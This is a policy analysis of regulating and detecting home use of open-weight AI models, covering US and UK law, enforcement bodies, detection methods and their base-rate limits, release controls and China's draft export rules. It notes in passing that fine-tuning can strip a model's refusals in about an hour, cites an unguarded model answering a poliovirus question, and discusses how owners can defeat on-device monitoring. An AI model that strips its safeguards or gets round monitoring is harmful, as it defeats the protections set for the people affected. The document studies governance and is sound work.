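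Anyone who wilfully broke the import ban would face the criminal penalties in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which go up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. "Wilfully" generally means the person knew they were doing something unlawful, so a hobbyist who had never heard of the ban would probably face a civil penalty at worst.

A second part of the bill bans Americans from doing AI research in China, or for or with Chinese companies, universities and government bodies. It also bans them from transferring information about AI research directly to or from such organisations. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen model alone at home isn't collaboration with the company. Posting the results on a public website probably isn't a direct transfer, but emailing them to Alibaba's engineers would be. Read literally, the ban might also cover downloading Alibaba's technical papers from its own website.

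An individual who broke these research rules could be fined up to $1 million, would lose any federal licences, contracts, grants and benefits, and could get no federal financial assistance for five years. The bill also adds the offence to the list of "aggravated felonies" in immigration law, so an immigrant convicted of it could be deported, even if they are a permanent resident.

Hawley probably did not mean the bill to reach people at home. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from the senator's office, describes it in terms of trade, companies and investment. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, criticised it as a sweeping measure that could damage American technology more than China's. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and the legislative tracker PolicyRisk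 still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026. It will lapse if it has not passed by January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI statute, and the only AI-specific rules for hobbyists are new criminal offences covering tools that generate intimate images or sexual images of children. These offences apply to individuals as well as companies, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating sexual images of children, or to possess or supply a thing made or adapted for that purpose. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program and information in electronic form, so a file of weights would qualify.

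Whether the offence covers a model depends largely on why someone made or changed it. An ordinary image model may be able to produce illegal pictures even if nobody made or adapted it for that purpose. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that the offence won't criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. These offenders train models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, discovered a web page linking to models made in the likeness of 128 named victims.

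British law already prohibits making or possessing the images themselves, whether they come from a camera or a computer, as Mondaq's *AI‑Generated Indecent Images* explains. The new offence would let police act against someone who has the model even if they find no images. It is one of the few laws anywhere that could make it a crime simply to keep certain weights on a home computer.

The law leaves little room for home research. Anyone who tests whether an image model will produce abuse images commits a crime if it does. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* acknowledges that this liability kept even AI developers from testing their own models. The government's solution is to let a minister authorise particular organisations to run such tests, which doesn't help a hobbyist. The new offence has a defence for a person who can prove that they acted to prevent,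 detect or investigate crime. Its wording doesn't limit the defence to the police, but a private tester couldn't be sure that a jury would accept it.

The offence covering sexual images of children was probably not yet in force in autumn 2026. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Secretary of State decides when it starts in England and Wales, while Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own versions and set their own dates. In late August the official text still marked all three versions as "Prospective". In October, Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reported that the government had already made it illegal to adapt a model to make such images. The official text is better evidence, but it is older than the newspaper report, so ministers may have brought the offence into force in between. The newspaper may instead have confused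 passing the Act with bringing it into force.

The same Act contains other offences that apply to what people keep on a private computer. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives 6 November 2026 as the start date for bans on possessing several kinds of pornographic image, including images of people who are under 16 or pretending to be. The bans cover AI-generated pictures that a reasonable person would take to show real people, including pictures made before that date. They do not cover erotic role-play in text, which is a common use of local models.

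For a home researcher in Britain using a text model, the Terrorism Act 2000 is probably a greater legal risk. Section 58 makes it a crime to record or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, with a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the person planned to use it. Someone who removes a model's refusals, asks it how to build a bomb and saves a workable answer could fall within that section. The Act allows a defence of reasonable excuse and gives academic research as an example, but it is much less certain that a hobbyist's experiment would count. American law is narrower. The federal offence of distributing instructions for making bombs or weapons of mass destruction requires that the person intend them to be used for a violent crime, or know that the recipient intends this.

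### Regulators and police

A regulator supervises organisations that have duties under its rules, and it can ask them for documents without suspecting them of anything. Police and prosecutors deal with crimes, and they generally need some reason to suspect one before they can use force or enter a home. The hobbyist in the example has no duties to an AI regulator and has committed no crime, so nobody in the table below has grounds to demand anything from them.

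| Body | Power over a company | Power over a private person |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents, test a general-purpose model, order its withdrawal and seek fines | None, unless the person is a provider |
| EU national authorities | Can inspect AI systems and business premises, order changes and impose fines | Almost none over personal use |
| California and New York attorneys general | Can sue large developers under the frontier laws | None under those laws |
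| US Commerce Department | Can control exports, block some foreign technology and impose penalties | Export rules bind individuals too, but none stops them downloading published weights |
| CAISI | Tests models, by agreement if they are closed | None |
| FBI | Investigates federal crimes | The same, with a warrant for most home searches |
| US state and local police | Investigate state crimes | The same, with a warrant for most home searches |
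| UK AISI | Tests models, by agreement if they are closed | None |
| UK police and National Crime Agency | Investigate crimes | Can arrest on reasonable suspicion, search (usually with a warrant) and seize devices |

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities oversee most other AI systems. Under the EU's general rules on product safety checks, their inspectors can enter premises that a business uses for its trade, but those rules don't give them a right to enter a hobbyist's home.

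CAISI and UK AISI are the government bodies that know most about what open-weight models can do, but they have no power over people who run the models. Like anyone else, they can download published weights and test them. If either found that a new model was dangerous, it could warn ministers, companies and the public, but it could not order a user to delete the model.

Of the regulators in the table, the Commerce Department has the strongest powers over individuals. Its export-enforcement agents can investigate and arrest a private person who ships restricted chips to China, for example. The Department can also prohibit dealings in technology from countries it considers adversaries. In 2024 it used that power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, but announced that people who went on using the software would face no penalty. If it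 ever acted against Chinese models, it might well take the same approach and target suppliers rather than users.

Under the Justice Department's guidelines, FBI agents can open an "assessment" without specific evidence of a crime, as long as they have an authorised purpose, such as preventing terrorism. During an assessment they can read public posts, check government records and interview people who agree to talk. An agent could read the hobbyist's write-up and visit to ask questions, but the hobbyist would not have to answer them.

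British police usually learn of a home user's crime from someone else. Under rules made in 2026, certain online platforms must report child sexual abuse material to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. Platforms can't see what a model produces offline, so they can report an offender only once that person shares something. The Crime and Policing Act also provides for Border Force officers to make a traveller unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect that it holds such material. Their scan takes about 15 seconds and looks only for images already in a police database, so it would miss a picture that someone had just made with a local model.

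Neither regulators nor the police are well suited to dealing with accidents in which a home user's agent gets into somebody else's computer. No regulator supervises the user. The main computer-crime laws in Britain and the United States generally require the person to have known that the access was unauthorised, or to have intended it, so a mistake would be hard to prosecute. Police might still seize the machine while they investigated. After that, it would mostly be up to the victim, who could sue for the damage if they could trace the agent to its source.

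## Could authorities detect what someone runs at home?

Authorities usually could not, unless the activity reached somebody else. A model running offline sends nothing out, so an investigator who can't examine the machine has to rely on records from shops, download sites, internet providers, electricity companies and online platforms, or on what acquaintances know. If the law allows police to collect this information, some of it can show that a person probably runs a model, but it reveals much less about what the person wants it for.

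### Purchases, downloads, traffic and power

The first evidence is usually the sale of a graphics card. The shop and the payment company know who bought it, and the type of card limits what the buyer can run. But Nvidia sells its RTX cards for games, and video editors and 3D artists buy them too, so a purchase doesn't show that the buyer runs AI models. Sales records also leave out anyone who bought a used card from a stranger. Compulsory chip registration would close some of these gaps, but the registry still wouldn't show what owners use their chips for.

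Hugging Face can log a downloader's internet address and, if they signed in, their account. Developers of open-weight models often also ask users to give contact details and accept a usage policy. These steps can record who obtained a model but can't control what happens afterwards, as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a paper on enforcing laws against sexual abuse imagery.

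How much a download reveals depends on the file. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), and downloading an ordinary Qwen or Gemma model is no sign of bad intent. Downloading a version with its refusals removed reveals slightly more, but horror writers and role-players on r/LocalLLaMA also want such versions. Small add-on files that adapt an image model to one purpose can reveal the most. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found 35,000 publicly hosted variants capable of making non-consensual images of individuals. Few people have an innocent reason to download one of those, though a researcher studying abuse would leave the same record. Download records also don't cover the copies people pass on through file-sharing sites, private forums and messaging channels.

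An internet provider can usually see which site a customer connects to and how much data passes, but encryption hides the name of the file. Fifteen gigabytes from Hugging Face is probably a model, but the same amount from a general file-sharing service could be a game. Running the model locally creates no internet traffic. A local agent that goes online does, but the provider would struggle to tell its traffic from the owner's browsing.

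The electricity company's meter measures the whole home's use, including any oven or electric car, typically at intervals of 15 minutes to an hour. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts, less than a third of what a 2-kilowatt heater uses, and a demanding game can make the card draw just as much power as AI work does. Short jobs add little to the reading. Sokhansanj cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 for an hour on one consumer graphics card, after which the model complied with nearly all the unsafe prompts it had originally refused. An hour at 575 watts uses about 0.6 kilowatt-hours, less than many tumble dryers use on a single load. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that even at large installations, power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

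### Outputs and tips

Outputs that reach other people are more useful to investigators because they can show harm, not just the ability to cause it. A platform has what its users post or send, and a hacked company has its own logs, but neither record necessarily shows that the person used a local model. Some image models add a watermark, a faint signal that identifies the model but not the user. Mai and colleagues report mixed findings on whether watermarks survive fine-tuning. People who share AI images rarely say how they made them, and a phishing email from a local model usually carries no watermark.

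A sexual image of a child distinguishes an offender from a gamer, because making the image is itself the crime. Other outputs are harder to interpret. A researcher who posts a model's dangerous answers to show that its safeguards have failed may look more suspicious to an outsider than a bomb-maker who posts nothing. Outputs also tend to appear only after the harm has begun.

Unlike meter readings or sales records, tips can contain evidence of intent, such as a threat or a boast. In the United States, platforms that become aware of sexual images of children must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. For fake nude images of adults, acquaintances may become a more important source of tips, because more victims are likely to know the offender. Mai and colleagues cite a study of the forum 4chan in which 55.8% of the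 targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. But tips can be mistaken or malicious. A flatmate who sees bomb-making instructions on a hobbyist's screen can't easily tell whether the hobbyist is testing a model or planning an attack.

### How one offender came to light

The case against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, began with a tip from Instagram. Court Watch described his arrest in May 2024 as the first of its kind. Prosecutors alleged that he used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make thousands of realistic images of children, many of them sexual, and sent several to a 15-year-old boy in Instagram messages. Instagram reported his account to NCMEC for distributing the images, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*. ABC News' *AI-generated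 child sexual abuse images are spreading* also traces his capture to the messages.

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, NCMEC sent Wisconsin police two reports about the account in November 2023, and officers searched Anderegg's home the following February. During the search he confirmed that he was familiar with Stable Diffusion. Investigators found that he had installed it on his devices, along with add-ons for producing genitalia. They also found evidence of the explicit prompts he had allegedly typed.

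These are prosecutors' allegations from the time of his indictment, and nothing in them suggests that anyone noticed him running the model. Authorities learned of him because he allegedly sent the images over a service that reports such material. If he had kept them to himself, the police would probably have had no reason to look. One case can't show how often offenders are caught, and a collection of such cases would be biased because police mostly learn of people who share something.

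### What a seized computer can show

Examining a computer reveals far more than any outside record, but it may still leave the owner's purpose unclear. Mai and colleagues describe a case where investigators seize a device that holds an image generator but no prompts or output files. A Texas law, like the British offence, depends on the intention behind a generator, and the generator's abilities alone don't establish that. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under these laws that might show how courts will decide.

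Investigators could look at filenames, where the model had circulated and how people advertised it. They could also test whether its training included particular abuse images. These tests don't consistently achieve the very low false-alarm rates that legal use would require, although they work better on small add-ons trained on a few pictures. Detection is also difficult because two files that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, an ordinary image editor combined with an add-on for one person's face could produce fake nudes of that person.

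Investigators who have every prompt a person typed into a language model may still be unsure whether that person intended a crime. A hobbyist testing what the model refuses to answer types many of the same questions as a criminal, and both may save the answers. Investigators would then need other evidence, such as research notes, messages to friends or purchases of chemicals.

### Why a good detector would still flag mostly innocent people

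Authorities could combine all these records in a program that scores every home user for risk. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 home users plan serious harm, and that the program catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That is far more accurate than the evidence so far gives reason to expect.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
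| Plan serious harm | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Everyone else | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The share of alarms that are correct is then:

9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

About one in 112 flagged cases involves someone who plans harm. If each case takes a week, one officer working 46 weeks a year would need about 22 years to investigate them all, and would still miss the tenth person, whom the detector didn't flag. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about nine people in a million, roughly a hundredth of the assumed rate of false alarms.

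A second test of the same quality, run on the 1,009 flagged people, would leave about eight true alarms and one false alarm, but only if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. The traces described above tend to produce the same mistakes. A keen hobbyist may have an expensive card, a folder of uncensored models and a high electricity bill, all for the same innocent reason.

Investigators do better if they start with a smaller group that contains a higher proportion of offenders. Suppose platforms and acquaintances report 1,000 people, of whom 100 are planning harm. The same detector would then produce 90 true alarms and about one false one. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the tips have already excluded most people who aren't planning harm. Such a tool would therefore be more useful for prioritizing existing leads than for searching the whole population.

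### Monitoring from inside the machine

Authorities could instead try to monitor the computer itself, for example through client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own device inspects content there and reports what it flags. The simplest version calculates a digital fingerprint for each picture, compares it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images, and reports any match. Social media platforms already use "perceptual hashes", fingerprints that match visually similar images, to find copies of known pictures. Scanning on the device would extend the check to files that the owner never uploads.

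Like the scan at the British border, this check would miss a picture that a local model has just made. Catching one would require a classifier that judges unfamiliar images, and classifiers make mistakes. With a language model, the software would have to read the prompts and answers and guess the user's purpose. It could look for model files instead, but fine-tuning or quantisation changes the file, so an exact fingerprint no longer matches. Mai and colleagues say that methods for recognising altered models are still at an early stage. Even a correct match would usually show only that the owner has a model that anyone may download.

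Chips or operating systems could also report what kind of work the computer is doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether this could reveal AI training. The researchers took nine readings that Nvidia cards already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second, and trained a classifier to recognise AI training from the pattern. Training tends to stand out because the chip has to work out how to adjust the weights as well as compute an answer, and the adjustment step takes about twice as much computation as the answer.

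In 1,404 runs on nine types of card, including gaming cards, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most challenging disguised workloads. The classifier also mistook 3.06% of other work for training. At that rate, a million home computers each running one job other than training would produce about 30,600 false alarms. Most of the correct alarms would come from hobbyists lawfully fine-tuning models, and people who misuse a downloaded model often don't need to train it.

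Rahman and Tajdari consider it a privacy advantage that the readings reveal neither the model nor the data. For the same reason, an observer can't tell from the readings whether someone is fine-tuning a model to improve its Dutch or to remove its refusals. The test also provides little evidence about gamers, because its non-AI work was mainly scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and video processing, and the researchers don't name games as a category.

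When the owner controls the hardware, Rahman and Tajdari have to assume that the owner can't switch off the readings or substitute false ones, and they acknowledge that software alone cannot guarantee this. Client-side scanning has the same problem, because the owner of an ordinary PC can remove programs, install a different operating system or keep the machine offline so that no report leaves it.

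A tamper-resistant chip would be harder to get around. Gomes favours chips that can attest to what they are running by producing a signed statement that others can check. One measure Gomes lists would cap the computing power available for work without such a statement. Gomes recognises that older hardware and civil liberties are obstacles. Older hardware alone could delay any effect for years, since Osman runs a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on an RTX 3090, a card released in 2020.

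### Controls that depend on a company

The methods that work well on commercial AI services have no obvious equivalent at home. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, published in September, classifies 20 mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use:

- six for monitoring, such as counting the tokens in each request and tracing requests to an account
- seven for verification, such as cryptographically signing an agent's use of tools
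- seven for enforcement, such as filtering answers, limiting the rate of requests and suspending a service

Ansari rates 15 of the mechanisms as deployable now, because at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. Two are near-term, two need further research, and one, measuring the power each request uses, is speculative. These ratings are one person's judgements, although a second rater scored seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating.

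The ratings are based on evidence from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, so 15 out of 20 can't be used to judge what would work at home. Ansari concludes that there is "no shared monitoring substrate at all" for a model running on a consumer machine outside any supervised network.

Ansari also rates 13 of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a user with few resources, but none as adequate against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure. A home user has far fewer resources than a state but can also run models without the company's service. For local use, Ansari falls back on governing the hardware, which raises the difficulties with chips already discussed.

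Sokhansanj reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 review, arguing that local use undermines all three kinds of existing protection: technical safeguards, government rules and voluntary commitments. To tell private data analysis from the making of harmful deepfakes, authorities would have to monitor personal computers, which Sokhansanj rejects as both impractical and a violation of individual rights.

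As alternatives, Sokhansanj suggests voluntary labels for AI-made content and community oversight of open-source projects, whose code and documentation are public. That oversight could give early warning of a dangerous model, but it would cover only the people who publish models, not those who download them. Sokhansanj also proposes "ethical runtime environments", optional safety software that users can adjust or switch off. A criminal would leave it off, but a researcher studying dangerous abilities could have it log every test, which might help if the police asked about the work.

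## Could controls on release and downloading work?

Authorities can see very little of what happens on a home computer, so most proposals for controlling open-weight models would apply earlier, while a company still handles the file. A government could regulate the developer, repositories such as Hugging Face, cloud companies that rent computers to people whose own aren't powerful enough, businesses that build products on the model, or the home user.

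| Measure | Companies | Ordinary home users | Offender who already has a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developer pays for tests and may have to hold a model back | Get some models late or never | Keeps the old model, may miss a better one |
| Staged release | Developer waits to publish the weights | Wait | Keeps the old model, while others have time to prepare |
| Refusal to host | Repositories and clouds remove the model | Have to look for copies elsewhere | No effect |
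| Identity checks on downloads | Repositories check and record identities | Lose anonymity | No effect |
| Ban on business use | Have to switch models | Little direct effect | No effect |
| Ban on possession | Have to delete the model | Have to delete it or break the law | Faces an extra charge if police find it |

Only a ban on possession applies to an offender who already has a copy, and police would have to find the copy to enforce the ban. The other measures can at most keep that person from getting a better model later.

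### Testing and staging a release

A tester can check a closed model with its refusals and filters in place, because that is how people will use it. The same test would be close to useless for an open-weight model, since someone with a gaming card can remove the refusals in about an hour. The test has to measure what the model can do after an attacker has modified it. OpenAI did this with the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. It fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that the copy still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much risk a release adds, although OpenAI was testing its own product and an attacker might find better training methods.

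MacCarthy wants mandatory tests for open and closed models alike, and a ban on any model that fails. He considers the objection that testing is pointless because bad actors will strip out the safeguards. To illustrate the danger, he describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy does not report whether the instructions would have worked, which a proper test would have to establish. His reply to the objection is that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. This is true but not very strong, because a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training data and refuse the job. A better reply is that testers can remove the safeguards before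 the test, so the result doesn't depend on them.

Regulators would also need to decide what counts as failing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares the EU, the US, China and the UK, found no commonly adopted standards for when developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes tiers of openness that would let developers release more as they demonstrate safety. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the Drupal web software and a supporter of open weights, sets a much higher bar for blocking a release in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He argues that a government would need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would.

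These proposals differ mainly in who has the burden of proof. The tiers require a developer to show that a model is safe before fully releasing it, while Buytaert's test allows the release unless the government can show danger. Evidence like the wet-lab trial's, which is compatible with AI giving novices no help or a good deal of it, would therefore prevent a full release under the tiers but not under Buytaert's test.

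Buytaert's second condition is especially awkward for the United States, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Congress could order Meta to hold back a model but has no such power over Z.ai. MacCarthy would therefore make safety testing a condition of access to the American market for foreign models as well. That gives a Chinese company with American customers a reason to cooperate, but much less reason to one content to publish the weights in China and let Americans download them.

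A developer can also release a model in stages, first as a hosted service, then to selected testers, and finally as a public download. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights. Once a flaw is fixed, a hacker who later gets the model can't exploit it. A similar delay wouldn't provide the same protection against biological threats, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in the two weeks that Z.ai waited.

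The middle stage is the weak one because it gives outsiders the model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download them. A hosted stage doesn't carry this risk, and it lets the developer withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

### Download sites and cloud hosts

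Once a foreign developer has published a dangerous model, the American government can still order Hugging Face to remove it. Most hobbyists would notice, but they could find another copy with little effort. Alibaba runs a repository, ModelScope, from China, and volunteers can share files with each other without a central site. At 100 megabits per second, a 30-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes 20 minutes to download. GLM-5.3, at 160 GB, takes about three and a half hours.

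A repository could check the identity of everyone who downloads a model instead of removing it. Just Security, a national-security law site, argues that export controls on open models would force developers to run such checks, destroying "the core of open access" while doing little about misuse at home. An American planning an attack in America would pass a check designed to keep out foreigners. Checking everyone might discourage some offenders unwilling to give their names, and it could give police a list of leads after an attack. Like any other download record, the list would have gaps and include innocent people.

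Cloud companies matter most for the largest models. A 2-trillion-parameter model needs about 32 gaming cards, so most users have to rent the computing power. MacCarthy points out that an American ban can reach Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a cloud company that sells access to ready-made models can easily drop one. It is harder to stop a customer who rents an empty machine and copies the weights onto it, because the company would have to inspect what customers store or run. A determined offender doesn't need a cloud company to run a model that fits on one gaming card.

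### Bans on business use and on possession

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who writes about how people use AI, said in June 2026 that a ban could bind firms but not people who download models. A firm has auditors and could lose customers and its reputation, so it would probably comply even if nobody inspected its computers. According to MacCarthy, many American startups and larger companies use Chinese open models, so switching could be expensive.

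A ban on business use probably wouldn't prevent the harms that one person could do at home, because a hacker or bioterrorist can ignore it. It might reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, or protect American AI companies from cheap competition. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has published a commentary arguing that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares them with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, and blames those tariffs for higher prices. A business ban would affect home users indirectly if companies stopped adapting their software to the banned models.

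A ban on possession is the only one of these measures that directly covers the person at home. Police would usually discover a violation only after seizing a computer for some other reason, so the ban would mostly add a charge to other cases, much as Britain's offence covering tools for making sexual images of children probably will. A ban would burden lawful users much more than the British offence, which targets tools made or adapted for abuse. If a government banned a general-purpose model, everyone who had downloaded it to write code or translate letters would have to delete it, including from old backups they may have forgotten.

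### Would an imperfect ban still help?

The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues against a ban: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." He expects an American ban to stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and sexual images of children even though some people break those laws. He thinks a ban would drive dangerous models underground and make them as unattractive to ordinary users as the trade in stolen credit cards.

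Peng and MacCarthy could both be right, because Peng is talking about whether copies will still exist and MacCarthy about how many people will look for them. To use invented numbers, suppose 100,000 people would download a model if it were legal, and 10 of them would use it to attempt serious harm. Suppose also that a ban would stop 95% of the lawful users but only 40% of the offenders, who are more motivated. The ban would prevent four attempts, and about 95,000 lawful users would lose the model, or nearly 24,000 for each attempt prevented. That might be a good trade if each attempt carried a real risk of a pandemic, but a very bad one if each was a phishing campaign.

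The offenders who give up are also likely to be the least capable. Someone who can't find a file-sharing link is unlikely to be able to grow a virus. This weakens MacCarthy's argument more for biological threats than for fraud or fake nudes, where people with little skill can do a lot of damage.

His comparisons have limits too. Somebody has to make and transport a gun, whereas copying a file costs almost nothing. Sexual images of children are a closer comparison, since they are files and many countries ban possessing them. But such a ban places little burden on lawful people, because the images have practically no legitimate use.

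Files for 3D-printed guns are a better historical test because, like model weights, they are easy to copy and have lawful users. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted designs for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol. Within days the US State Department told the group to take them down, saying that posting them might amount to exporting weapons data without a licence. The group complied, but said people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on The Pirate Bay. Years of lawsuits followed, partly over whether such files count as speech, which is also disputed for model weights. In 2018 the State Department agreed to let the group publish, but several states sued and a federal judge blocked publication. Rules issued in 2020 require a Commerce Department licence to post files online that a printer can turn directly into a gun.

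None of this stopped people from sharing the designs or improving them. The FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine that appeared in 2020, was designed for places where people can't easily buy gun parts, and police in several European countries have since seized examples. So Peng's prediction held up well for determined people. MacCarthy can point out that major design-sharing sites refuse to host gun files and that printed guns still seem to be a small part of gun crime. However, the low share may have more to do with how easily American criminals can get ordinary guns. New South Wales went further than the United States in 2015 by making it a crime to possess the files, with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

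Controls could be more useful for AI models than for gun files because models improve quickly. An offender who keeps an old copy and can't get new ones falls further behind defenders each year. But this only helps against harms where offenders and defenders compete, such as hacking. A model that could help someone make a virus in 2027 would be just as much help in 2030.

### The American dispute over Kimi K3

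Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, according to Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. Between those dates, a dispute broke out in Washington over Chinese open-weight models, and some officials were reportedly considering measures to stop American companies from using them. MacCarthy describes the proposals as retaliation for the alleged use of American models' answers to train Chinese ones. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List to protect American investment in AI. That list restricts exports to the companies on it, so adding Moonshot would not by itself have made downloading Kimi K3 illegal.

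Safety was therefore only part of the argument. Stout (2026) observed that week in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the fight was less about what AI could do than about who may build, copy and distribute it.

More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter, hosted by Microsoft (2026), defending open weights. They argue that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, and that open weights let many more people find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. According to Buytaert, Amodei also supported mandatory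 safety testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Both sides had commercial interests, since Microsoft rents out computers on which customers run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. They disagreed less about a general ban than the accusations suggested. It is harder to decide what should happen when a model looks dangerous in tests but hasn't yet hurt anyone. A rule that required demonstrated harm would carry the same risk as Scott Alexander's advice to wait for a first shock.

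Export controls work differently on closed and open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for customers worldwide, which a developer can't do once it has published a model's weights. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, where a government can regulate a few identifiable parties.

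*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) proposes four classes of American intervention to address biological risks from open-weight models. Three would apply only if the government first concluded that the models posed an unacceptable risk, for instance after standardised tests of dangerous capabilities. This condition would rule out a ban based only on a model's nationality, but the government would still decide how much risk is unacceptable. The author hopes better safeguards will make these three classes of intervention unnecessary.

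The United States seems to have ended the year without a ban. The voluntary federal review of new models apparently excluded open weights in August. In November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) was still asking what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The same month, the Commerce Department formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 (Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026). That rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. Its replacement is about chips and data centres.

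An earlier government report gives some reasons for this restraint. NTIA, the telecommunications agency that recommended monitoring in 2024, warned that restricting the publication of weights could slow safety research and push investment and talent abroad. It added that restrictions on particular classes of model might do less harm.

### China's draft export rules

China is better placed than the United States to stop the release of many leading open-weight models, because their developers are there. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November.

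Under the draft, exporting the core technology of a large AI model, including its weights, would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains them:

- **Training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP.** The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that, so no released Chinese model was thought to qualify as of 20 October.
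- **At least 2 trillion parameters.** Four Chinese models qualified, including Kimi K3. A developer could avoid this condition by making a model slightly smaller.
- **A place in the world's top ten.** The ranking could be for overall performance, but also for a single quality such as safety, training efficiency or how often people use the model. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and existing rankings often disagree.

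The first two conditions cover models that hardly anyone runs at home. The third could in theory apply to a model that fits on a gaming graphics card, if it ranked first on a measure such as training efficiency.

A model that meets one of the conditions might still reach the public under the draft. MOFCOM would exclude technology that is already public. For new open-source releases, a ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences, issued almost as soon as the developer files the paperwork, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The spokesperson also said that the controls on large models would not cover access through a website or app, or lightweight versions that run on users' own devices.

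A separate ban covers exports of some AI technology for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI-assisted tools for discovering vulnerabilities would need a licence if they met certain thresholds, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). It isn't clear how officials would treat a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking. If they decided the ban covered it, an automatic licence presumably wouldn't be available.

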